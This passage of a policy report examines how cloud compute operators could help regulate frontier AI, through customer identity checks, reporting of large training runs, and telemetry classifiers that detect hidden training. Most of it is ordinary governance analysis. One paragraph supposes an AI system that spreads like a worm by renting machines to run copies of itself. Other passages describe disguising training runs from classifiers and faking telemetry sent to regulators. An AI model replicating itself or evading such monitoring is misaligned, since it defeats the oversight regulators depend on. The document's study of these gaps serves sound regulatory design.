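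Computing can also shift between the two groups. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of a second site. If Anthropic had been renting Colossus 1 by the end of 2025, the rented share would have been 53 percent.

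Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest served smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and other uses, so the computing that frontier developers rent has room to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. Epoch calculates that if the two companies had 20 percent of world compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years. Cloud providers would then host more frontier computing, unless the two companies started building their own data centers.

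### Kraakman's test for gatekeepers

The conditions drawn from fuel tax concern collecting money. A different test applies when the law wants one firm to prevent another's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs that they did not commit but might have prevented, as when an accountant's client commits fraud. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full:

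1. The misconduct is serious and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties. His examples were mostly professionals such as lawyers and accountants. Van Loo (2020) describes how governments have since made large companies police other businesses too.

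Operators meet the first condition only for some developers. California's fines stop at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic reportedly spent about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals roughly 22 minutes of its computing bill. But that is mostly because California chose a low fine. The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which a large developer would notice. Operators are most useful where penalties are weaker, which is when the developer is hidden, abroad or nearly bankrupt, or when the harm is so large that no company could pay for it.

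The second condition holds fairly clearly. A provider wants customers to pay their bills and not disrupt the service, and neither gives it a reason to care whether a developer assessed its risks honestly. Some operators also own stakes in the developers they serve.

If one provider refuses a large customer, the customer can move its work to another, so the same rule has to bind all of them. OpenAI has rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic has nearly as many suppliers. Refusal is more effective during a shortage, when other providers have less spare capacity. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which suggests that few providers had tens of thousands of idle chips for a customer that another had turned away. A shortage does less to stop small customers, who can always find a few chips somewhere.

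Whether operators meet the fourth condition depends on the task. Kraakman distinguished three roles. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer refuses people who fail a simple check, and a chaperone supervises a client closely over time. An operator could act as a bouncer at modest cost by checking whether a customer has registered with the government. It could also act as a whistleblower about very large workloads, which it can already see in its billing records. Judging a developer's safety tests would require it to act as a chaperone with access to the developer's code and data. Innocent customers would bear little of the cost if the duties applied only above a high threshold.

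Holding a gatekeeper liable may be a poor use of the law even if the gatekeeper passes the test. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where adding it deters wrongdoing more efficiently than punishing wrongdoers alone, which is very hard to show. He also supported a proposal to make gatekeepers report suspicions about clients, but he saw problems with both full and narrow immunity for those who report. Full immunity gives a gatekeeper less reason to keep looking after it has reported, while under narrow immunity the report may increase its liability by proving that it knew of warning signs. A reporting duty for cloud providers would also have to settle how much immunity to give.

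### The case for binding developers instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing duties on frontier AI companies. Their sample law covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. That makes developers about as few as the large operators, and developers know far more than operators do.

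They mainly argue against laws that apply to a model once its training compute passes a threshold, because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing when a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

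The computing used to train a model is also becoming harder to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or keep training a model after release. Lawmakers have to decide how much of that computing counts, and two states might decide differently. Counting is even harder for an operator, because its records show chip-hours but not which of them belonged to a particular run. Most of a developer's research computing may go to work other than the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a minority of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

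Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might lose a poorly guarded, powerful algorithm to a foreign government. An employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one can act by itself and the other has information about making biological weapons. A law that applies to the whole company can address all of these dangers, for example by requiring a chief risk officer or regular disclosures of new capabilities. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one.

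They are less worried about evasion. A developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion, but banking and labor law already have tests for treating such companies as one. The split would also be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier, and a frontier laboratory can't operate from a post office box, as some shell companies in the gasoline frauds did.

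Lawmakers have mostly followed this route so far. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The argument from knowledge is a good one. A rule about how carefully a company tests its models or guards its secrets can sensibly apply only to that company.

### What operators could add

Developers' knowledge helps a regulator only if they report it truthfully. ARI, a campaigning group, judges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. Changing a voluntary commitment is different from lying to a regulator, but ARI's account suggests that developers are less likely to keep commitments that become burdensome.

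A cloud provider's records could expose a developer that misstated how much computing it used or when a very large job started. The provider's bills would also help enforce the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Regulators don't need those bills to identify OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. But a newcomer that planned to spend $1 billion without announcing it would probably appear in a cloud provider's accounts before a regulator had heard of it.

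Operators would also see developers that the spending trigger leaves out. The 10^26 run described earlier uses about 130 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 each, these would cost about $390 million, so a company could train a model large enough to fall under California's law and still spend well under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to developers behind the frontier and that they have no very good answer if this happens.

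Duties on developers and duties on operators are compatible, because a government can regulate developers without relying only on their word. Developers should bear the duties about conduct, while operators are better placed to confirm size and identity. A government can get that outside confirmation for OpenAI and Anthropic, but mostly not for Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### Gaps that a wider definition would close

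A law could define an operator narrowly, as a firm that rents computing to outside customers, or broadly, as any firm that controls more than a certain amount of AI computing, regardless of how the firm uses it.

The wide definition would add the 52 percent of frontier compute that comes mostly from developers' own companies. Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that a scheme for compute providers might eventually have to include in-house computing, and have large technology companies monitor and keep records of their own use. The wide definition would also keep the duty in place when chips change roles. Under the narrow definition, the duty at Colossus 1 would begin when SpaceX rented it to Anthropic and end when the rental ended, even though the rental did not change the machines. Google has the same problem within one fleet, since about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud division and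 the company can shift chips between uses. However, the wide definition would not make in-house records independent.

Another gap is finished models that cloud companies offer as a service. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks cloud companies may use up to 5 percent of the world's AI compute to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models combined in this way. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their definition of a compute provider because the customer gets access to a model, not to the hardware. A definition based on control of the chips would include them, and it should be fairly easy to apply because the cloud company knows which model it is running.

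A wide definition can also deal with a company that trains one model in several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. The main reason to do it is electricity. The largest runs already need well over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could build smaller sites near power plants with spare capacity and operate them as one cluster. A rule that adds up a customer's computing use across all of an operator's sites would catch such a run, which a threshold for each building would miss.

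The rule fails if the sites belong to different operators, because each operator sees only its own part. Kryś and colleagues expect such splits to be hard to detect unless providers share information. Tuch suggested that, similarly, several gatekeepers working on one financial deal may each know too little to be suspicious until they share what they know.

Landlords are a harder case because calling them operators would require them to report on workloads they cannot see. A narrower duty to name every tenant above some level of power use would help the government find operators it did not know about, but it would not show what those operators were doing. OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 imply a little over one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a cluster of 60,000 would draw around 65 megawatts, and no landlord would overlook a tenant of that size.

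### Gaps that no definition would close

**Operators under other governments.** Based on Epoch's ownership figures, foreign companies own between about 5 and 29 percent of AI compute, which American law would miss. The share would be 5 percent if every firm outside China and the five largest were American, and 29 percent if none were. The true number is somewhere between, since some of these firms, including CoreWeave and SpaceX, are American. Epoch's share for Chinese companies excludes the chips they rent abroad, and American rules may reach some of that computing.

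Even the minimum, 5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, is one million, enough for more than a dozen training clusters of 60,000 each. Heim and colleagues think their scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because developers might otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

Any threshold exempts some clusters, and a model below it can be very capable, as o1-mini was. A government could lower the threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 operations, but a 90-day run at that level needs about 6,000 H100s instead of 60,000, and many more companies can supply that. If the threshold were lowered far enough, regulators would have thousands of small firms to supervise, as in the gasoline system of the early 1980s.

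Kryś and colleagues use "decentralized training" only for runs in which many independent participants contribute chips over the internet and nobody is fully in charge. Ordinary internet links are far too slow for the usual training method, in which all the chips exchange results after every step. In the newer methods, each participant trains a copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The participants then share compressed summaries of their changes, merge them and start again. During the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, participants worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time.

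Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest frontier models. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts the trends will continue, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. Splitting a run among eight participants also reduces performance about as much as cutting its compute by a third, and the loss grows with the number of participants.

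Later runs have been larger. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. Its developers found it broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, reports that there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and thought the result would have pleased a user in 2023 or 2024. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports an early run at 100 billion parameters that split the model into 16 stages so each participant could contribute a single older chip. The run reached roughly 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center.

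These projects can reach legal thresholds without reaching the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed while the frontier advances. Epoch estimated the effective speed of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about three and a half years, but a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold, would take only about four months. The estimate looks high for 160 chips, so the real times may be several times longer. Even then, a network ten times the size could practically reach the EU's threshold.

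*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if decentralized training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. It cites Mueller, a skeptic who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. Epoch expects decentralized runs to stay behind the frontier until at least 2030, which is compatible with the warning. The skeptics' case is weaker for the most advanced models. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can adopt the same techniques and will still have far more chips, and that the new methods change where the computing can happen without reducing how much a model needs.

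No definition of "operator" helps much here. A law could cover every participant with eight chips, but it would also cover a very large number of harmless firms and hobbyists. For now, most projects have an organization or server that coordinates the work, and a government could put a duty on that coordinator. For instance, Covenant's system used a validator to choose which contributions to accept in each round. Several developers want to remove such central points, which would leave no one a government could order to stop the project.

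A developer can take a model released by someone else and train it a little more to add a skill or remove a safeguard. The original training may have used 10^26 operations, but an operator measures only the added computation, which can be tiny. This work also suits scattered hardware because much of it is generating and scoring answers, which separate machines can do with little communication. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The results were unimpressive, and the new model did somewhat worse than the original in one later set of tests. Better-chosen training could do more with the same amount of computation, and the operator's measurements would not show the difference.

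**Open-weight models on small hardware.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without going through a large operator. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by about four months on average. In October 2026 the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. If these gaps persist, an operator who denies a dangerous customer access to a frontier model delays that customer by months, unless the customer needs a great deal of computing.

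Many harmful projects would need computing power from large data centers. Kryś and colleagues stress that publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it at large scale, because running many copies still takes expensive chips that are mostly in large clusters. An operator might notice a customer running thousands of copies to attack computer networks, but it has almost no chance of noticing one person who asks a single copy for help with a pathogen.

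An operator can best act on an open model before its release, while the developer still needs a large cluster to train it. But the open-weight model most capable at hacking in October 2026 came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and an American law could apply to its training only if Z.ai had rented chips from an operator under American jurisdiction.

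## Duties to identify customers

Cloud providers identify their customers mainly so they can bill them. When the Commerce Department asked about current practice in 2021, companies replied that providers had no standard questions for new customers but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require providers to find out much more.

The United States has two detailed proposals for a duty to identify customers, and neither is law. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers investigate the few customers who buy enough compute to train a frontier model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that providers identify every foreign customer, however small.

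The Commerce Department was mainly worried about hackers. Foreign attackers had been renting American servers, using them for break-ins and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not know who their customers were. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to draft identification rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added duties about foreign resellers and large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, included both sets of duties in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would cover "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software.

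### The two designs, step by step

| Step | Egan and Heim (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the provider checks | Any customer above the threshold | Every foreign customer, after asking all customers enough to tell who is foreign |
| Threshold | Roughly the compute behind leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 | None |
| Information | Incorporation papers, directors, tax number, purpose; birth date, home address and ID number of owners and key staff | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, internet addresses and times of access |
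| Beneficial owners | People with substantial control or at least 25% | The same |
| Resellers | Investigate who rents from the customer, where relevant | Resellers must run their own identification programs |
| Records | Keep them, for no stated period | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Refusal | When rules bar the customer, or it cannot explain its funding | Under a written policy that each provider draws up |
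| Fresh check | New contract, larger order or unexpected use | New owner, plus periodic review |

Egan and Heim's scheme sets its threshold as a total number of operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can keep a running total for each customer by multiplying the hours by the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because most need either far less computing or far more, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team.

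The running total includes all the compute a customer uses, including for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of its training run. A customer could therefore reach the threshold even if training its largest model took only a quarter to half of that amount. This matters little if reaching the threshold only leads to paperwork, but it would matter a good deal if it led to a cutoff of service.

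Commerce's proposal set no minimum size, and would have covered even free trials, because a hacker needs very little computing. A provider could stop checking once it had established that a customer and all its owners were "U.S. persons", which includes American companies and anyone located in the United States. It had to keep checking foreign customers until it had a reasonable belief about who they were, using documents, other methods or both. Commerce left out national identity numbers because companies had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Operators that use all their chips themselves had no duties under the proposal, since they have no customers.

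### Finding the people behind a company

Tracing a beneficial owner means following a chain of companies to the people who own or control them. Suppose an American company orders a large cluster. Its only shareholder is a holding company in another country, which five people own equally. Each person's 20 percent stake falls short of the 25 percent test, so the provider has to find out whether any of them has substantial control. Commerce was still asking for advice on how to define "substantial control." If one of the five is secretly acting for somebody else, the provider won't learn this from the ownership papers.

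Egan and Heim thought the information would be easy to collect, because companies already give it to their banks. They also hoped that a new federal registry of company owners would help expose shell companies. From January 2024, companies registered in the United States were to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, who controlled them.

FinCEN exempted American companies from that registry in March 2025, which left about 20,000 foreign firms with a duty to report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies*. Banks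 still have to ask corporate customers about their owners, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes a February 2026 order that lets them limit these checks to certain occasions, such as a customer's first account. A cloud provider investigating an American shell company would now have to rely much more on documents the company supplied.

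### Resellers, refusals and later changes

Commerce treated American resellers as providers, with the same duties, although a small reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program. It had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so it made their American suppliers responsible for them. A supplier would have to make each foreign reseller run an identification program and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days, which would also cut off the reseller's honest customers. Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers had that information.

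Both designs allow for customers who fail a check innocently. The Commerce proposal would require each provider to decide in advance when it would refuse an account, what limited use it would allow during checks, when it would close the account if checks kept failing, and how a legitimate customer could resolve the problem. Every year, the provider would certify to Commerce that it had updated its program and recorded how it dealt with customers it couldn't identify.

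Egan and Heim added an option between accepting and refusing a customer. The government would describe "high-risk" customers, and providers would report any that matched. Warning signs could include being on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, or an order much larger than leading models usually need. Most of these signs concern national security, except for the unusually large order, which could just as well come from a reckless American developer.

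A customer can also change after it has passed the initial check. The Commerce proposal relied partly on customers to report a change of owner, which a dishonest customer would not do. Egan and Heim would also have providers monitor how customers use the chips. If a company says it will run a finished model for the public, but its order and usage look like training, the provider should ask again. The type of cluster and the way its chips are connected are often enough to distinguish training a model from running one.

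### The clause on training large models

Section 7.308 of the Commerce proposal would have required a provider to file a report within 15 days whenever it knew, or had good reason to believe, that a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have reported to its American supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal.

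Besides the customer's identity, the report had to give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model weights. It also had to list any unauthorized access to the customer's weights or source code in the previous four years. It did not have to cover safety tests or the model's capabilities.

Commerce addressed some harder cases. If an American cloud company invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in computing credits, it had to report once it had reason to believe that the developer would spend the credits on such a model. If an American firm trained the model for a foreign client on machines in a rented data hall, the firm, not the landlord, had to report. A job that did not meet the technical conditions at the start could become reportable while it was running.

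The proposal left those technical conditions for Commerce to publish later and update as technology changed. They might include a compute threshold. The proposal's general definition covered models that could help with attacks on computers, "social engineering" or disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) objected that almost any large model could help with at least one of these, so providers might have to report nearly every foreign customer who trained one.

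The proposal's strongest tool was "special measures." After an investigation and talks with other departments, the commerce secretary could ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign customer or for customers in a whole country. Only a pattern of malicious cyber activity could justify a measure, which would last up to a year unless renewed. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply. A frontier training run can finish in 90 days, so this procedure was too slow to stop one.

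Breaking the rules could cost a provider $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. For a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that maximum is much higher than California's $1 million limit on penalties for developers.

### What companies and civil-liberties groups objected to

Most of the criticism concerned the breadth of the identification duty. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, argued that a provider must check every customer to be sure which ones are American. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. Commerce estimated the total yearly cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was wide mainly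 because Commerce did not know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837.

The two figures for a single check probably describe different work, since Commerce was averaging over ordinary accounts and a review that takes months sounds like one of a complicated company. The money would hardly matter to an AI developer, because $4,500 is about a thousandth of 1 percent of the $390 million that a training run of 10^26 operations costs at the rental price assumed earlier. The delay could matter more, because a 210-day review would take more than twice as long as the run.

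Critics also doubted that the checks would catch anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology predicted in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers would invent American identities or pay Americans to open accounts for them. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that such rules were unlikely to reduce abuse and could annoy allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order.

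This is a strong objection to a rule that examines only foreigners. It is weaker against Egan and Heim's scheme, which applies above the threshold whatever the customer's nationality, so pretending to be American would gain a customer nothing. A stand-in who can plausibly order tens of thousands of chips is also harder to find than one who can rent a server for a week.

The Institute for Security and Technology preferred another option in Commerce's proposal, under which a provider could be exempt from the identification duty if it ran a good program for detecting abuse. Staff would watch for warning signs such as suspicious identity papers or unusual activity. The institute asked Commerce to specify what such a program must contain and to give providers time to build one. This seems sensible for hacking, because an attack often produces traffic that a provider can recognize. But a reckless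 training run may look just like a careful one, and Commerce did not extend the exemption to the duty to report large training runs.

The most serious legal objection to the reporting duty was that it conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. This privacy law generally stops the government from compelling a public computing service to hand over customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that automatic reports would make providers break the law, and that the president's general emergency powers could not override it. The government could still demand records in a particular investigation, but it would need to know where to look, so subpoenas are a poor way to discover unknown developers. Congress could resolve the conflict by creating an exception to the Act.

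The center accepted that the duty to keep records was lawful but considered it too broad. Providers would hold payment details and access times for every foreign customer for two years, which would make the providers attractive to the hackers the rule was meant to deter. Americans would also have to prove their status. A driver's license is not enough, since foreigners can get one, so many Americans would have to send a passport. The provider might keep a copy in case of an audit, and the center wanted providers to destroy such documents promptly. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* added that governments would probably order providers to hand over the stored data.

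A high threshold would remove most of this problem, because journalists and dissidents do not rent frontier clusters. Microsoft, which had publicly called for KYC in 2023, also wanted narrower requirements. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that the company asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and collect only what would be most useful. Several trade associations, including SIIA (2024), suggested that Commerce consider the AI reporting clause separately.

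### An unfinished rule

Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule, so it has given no formal answer to these comments. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, described the rule as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's blog post, still described the final rule as forthcoming.

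In the proposal, Commerce responds to 21 earlier comments from 2021. Some companies had asked for flexibility, and Commerce let each provider design its own program. Others had warned that clever hackers would avoid the checks, but Commerce went ahead. It refused to exempt small providers, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the wider network.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the reporting clause and the duties for foreign resellers. The basic identification duty comes from a different order, which he signed in 2021. Since the revocation, the government has concentrated on export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one of these, a November 2026 rule on data centers that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would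 have required operators to check large domestic customers as well.

### Half a century of checks in finance

Banks have had duties of this kind for much longer. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive.

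Complying with financial crime rules cost $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, according to one industry estimate. The American figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allotted to FinCEN. Using private intermediaries saves the state a great deal of money but shifts most of the cost to the firms and their customers.

The effect of anti-money-laundering rules is hard to measure. Ronald Pol, a critic of the rules, estimated in a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice* that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. A 2011 United Nations study estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 percent of laundered money.

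Defenders of the rules think recovered money is the wrong measure, because checks may also deter some criminals and force others to use slower and riskier methods, and neither effect appears in seizure figures. The records also help investigators. The IRS's criminal investigators have reported that in more than four-fifths of the cases they recently recommended for prosecution, a bank or other business had filed a report involving the main suspect. That does not prove the reports led to the cases, because banks file enormous numbers of them, many about people who have done nothing wrong. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that governments had not collected the data needed to judge whether the system works. American auditors had much the same trouble judging the gasoline tax reform.

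It is easier to test whether intermediaries ask the right questions, as Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did in the experiment behind their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing who owned it, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner, normally from certified copies of identity documents. The researchers randomly varied the emails, so that some came from supposedly low-risk customers and others hinted at corruption or terrorism.

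In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Mentioning the international rules in the email did not make firms more careful, even when the researchers also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less careful.

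These percentages cover only firms that replied. Some firms may not have replied because they distrusted the customer, so a criminal's chance of success with any one firm was lower than 48 percent. A firm might also have asked for documents later, before it registered the company. But a criminal can write to many firms and needs only one to agree. The same is true of a developer looking for a careless cloud provider.

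### Fewer customers and larger contracts

Company-formation firms earn small fees from many strangers, whereas a cloud provider that rents out a frontier cluster signs a contract worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and wants to know that the customer can pay. The provider can afford to send staff to the customer's offices and spend weeks checking ownership documents. Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team could investigate some large customers, which would be infeasible for millions of bank accounts.

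Large contracts also tempt providers to check customers less carefully. The firms in the shell-company experiment became less careful when a customer offered a little extra money, and a provider with expensive idle chips may not want to look closely at someone who offers to rent them all. Egan and Heim therefore want penalties large enough to notice and rewards for employees who report violations. The history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that such a scheme will do little until a regulator punishes a violator.

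Even a thorough identity check would provide little information about whether a training run is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic would pass easily, and their incorporation papers don't describe how they test their models. Identity checks help more with developers that are hiding or have owners the law excludes. Egan and Heim proposed that, if the law required certain safety practices, a provider could ask for confirmation that a customer had followed them before giving it access. The provider would then be relaying the customer's own claim, unless a regulator or an outside auditor had checked it.

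The compute threshold keeps the scheme's burden low but also limits which risks it can detect. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialized models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and need little compute. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because checking everyone who trains a small model would give the government too much useless information.

They also mention an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, renting machines to run copies of itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity could hinder such a system. But a single copy would fall far below a threshold meant for frontier training, so the provider would not run the check. Commerce's rule had no minimum size, so it would have been more likely to catch the system, unless the system posed as an American.

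## Duties to measure and report large AI workloads

Checking a customer's identity doesn't show a cloud provider what the customer does with the chips. To report large training runs, the provider has to work out how many operations the customer has run and whether they were used to train a model. Counting operations is fairly simple, but recognizing training takes more judgment. Even a provider that does both can't see most of what a safety regulator would want to know about the model.

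### Counting the operations

The basic sum has four terms:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent utilization. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 6.2 × 10^25 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The customer passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about two weeks and the American states' threshold of 10^26 after about 145 days.

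The provider can get everything except utilization from its billing records and the chip's specifications. If utilization is unknown, it can assume 100 percent and calculate the most operations the customer could have run. At full speed this cluster would need 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a customer who rents it for 50 days can't have crossed the threshold. Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate and think it useful mainly for finding the few customers who could have trained a frontier model. The provider must use the peak speed for the number format the customer used, though. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a customer who used the faster format could reach the threshold in 29 days.

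For a 150-day rental, the ceiling can't show whether the customer crosses 10^26 operations, because that happens only if utilization exceeds about 39 percent. The provider then needs what Heim and colleagues call an empirical estimate, based on measurements from the machines. Chips have built-in counters for the instructions they execute, although reading the counters may require a tool from the chip maker. The provider can also measure how fast data moves between a chip and its memory, or how much power each machine draws. Power is a rough guide, since it doesn't rise in proportion to the work. Because a customer can split a run between providers, Heim and colleagues want each provider to record how fast the customer is computing as well as the total.

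Even a perfect count of a customer's computing includes everything the customer ran, such as models answering questions from the public, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of any single training run.

### Telling training from other work

During training, the chips repeat the same cycle many thousands of times. They process a batch of data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, exchange their results and update the parameters. Running a finished model, called inference, doesn't change the parameters, and the work arrives whenever users send requests.

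Much of the difference between training and inference shows up in data that operators already collect. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large industrial load that runs at or near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies unpredictably. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers that found about 3 percent of power capacity was spare in training and 21 percent in inference. Chips in training reach peak power use together, so the operator has to supply enough power for all of them at once.

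Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider begin by listing which of its cluster types are large enough for frontier training. The list could be short, because providers tend to specialize in a few kinds of hardware. The provider would record known workloads on each type and use the recordings to write rules or train a classifier. It would then ask customers on those clusters what they planned to run and compare their answers with the measurements. Staff would investigate unclear cases.

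Researchers had already used a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips to build classifiers that distinguished types of AI work with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial providers would do as well, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

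### Experiments in 2026

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognize ML training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier to catch the disguises. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the work or require access to a customer's code or data.

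A cloud provider can trust these readings more than a regulator can, because the provider, not the customer, controls the machines. An operator running its own company's AI workloads could send a regulator invented readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. This is a serious limitation because roughly half of frontier compute belongs to developers' own companies.

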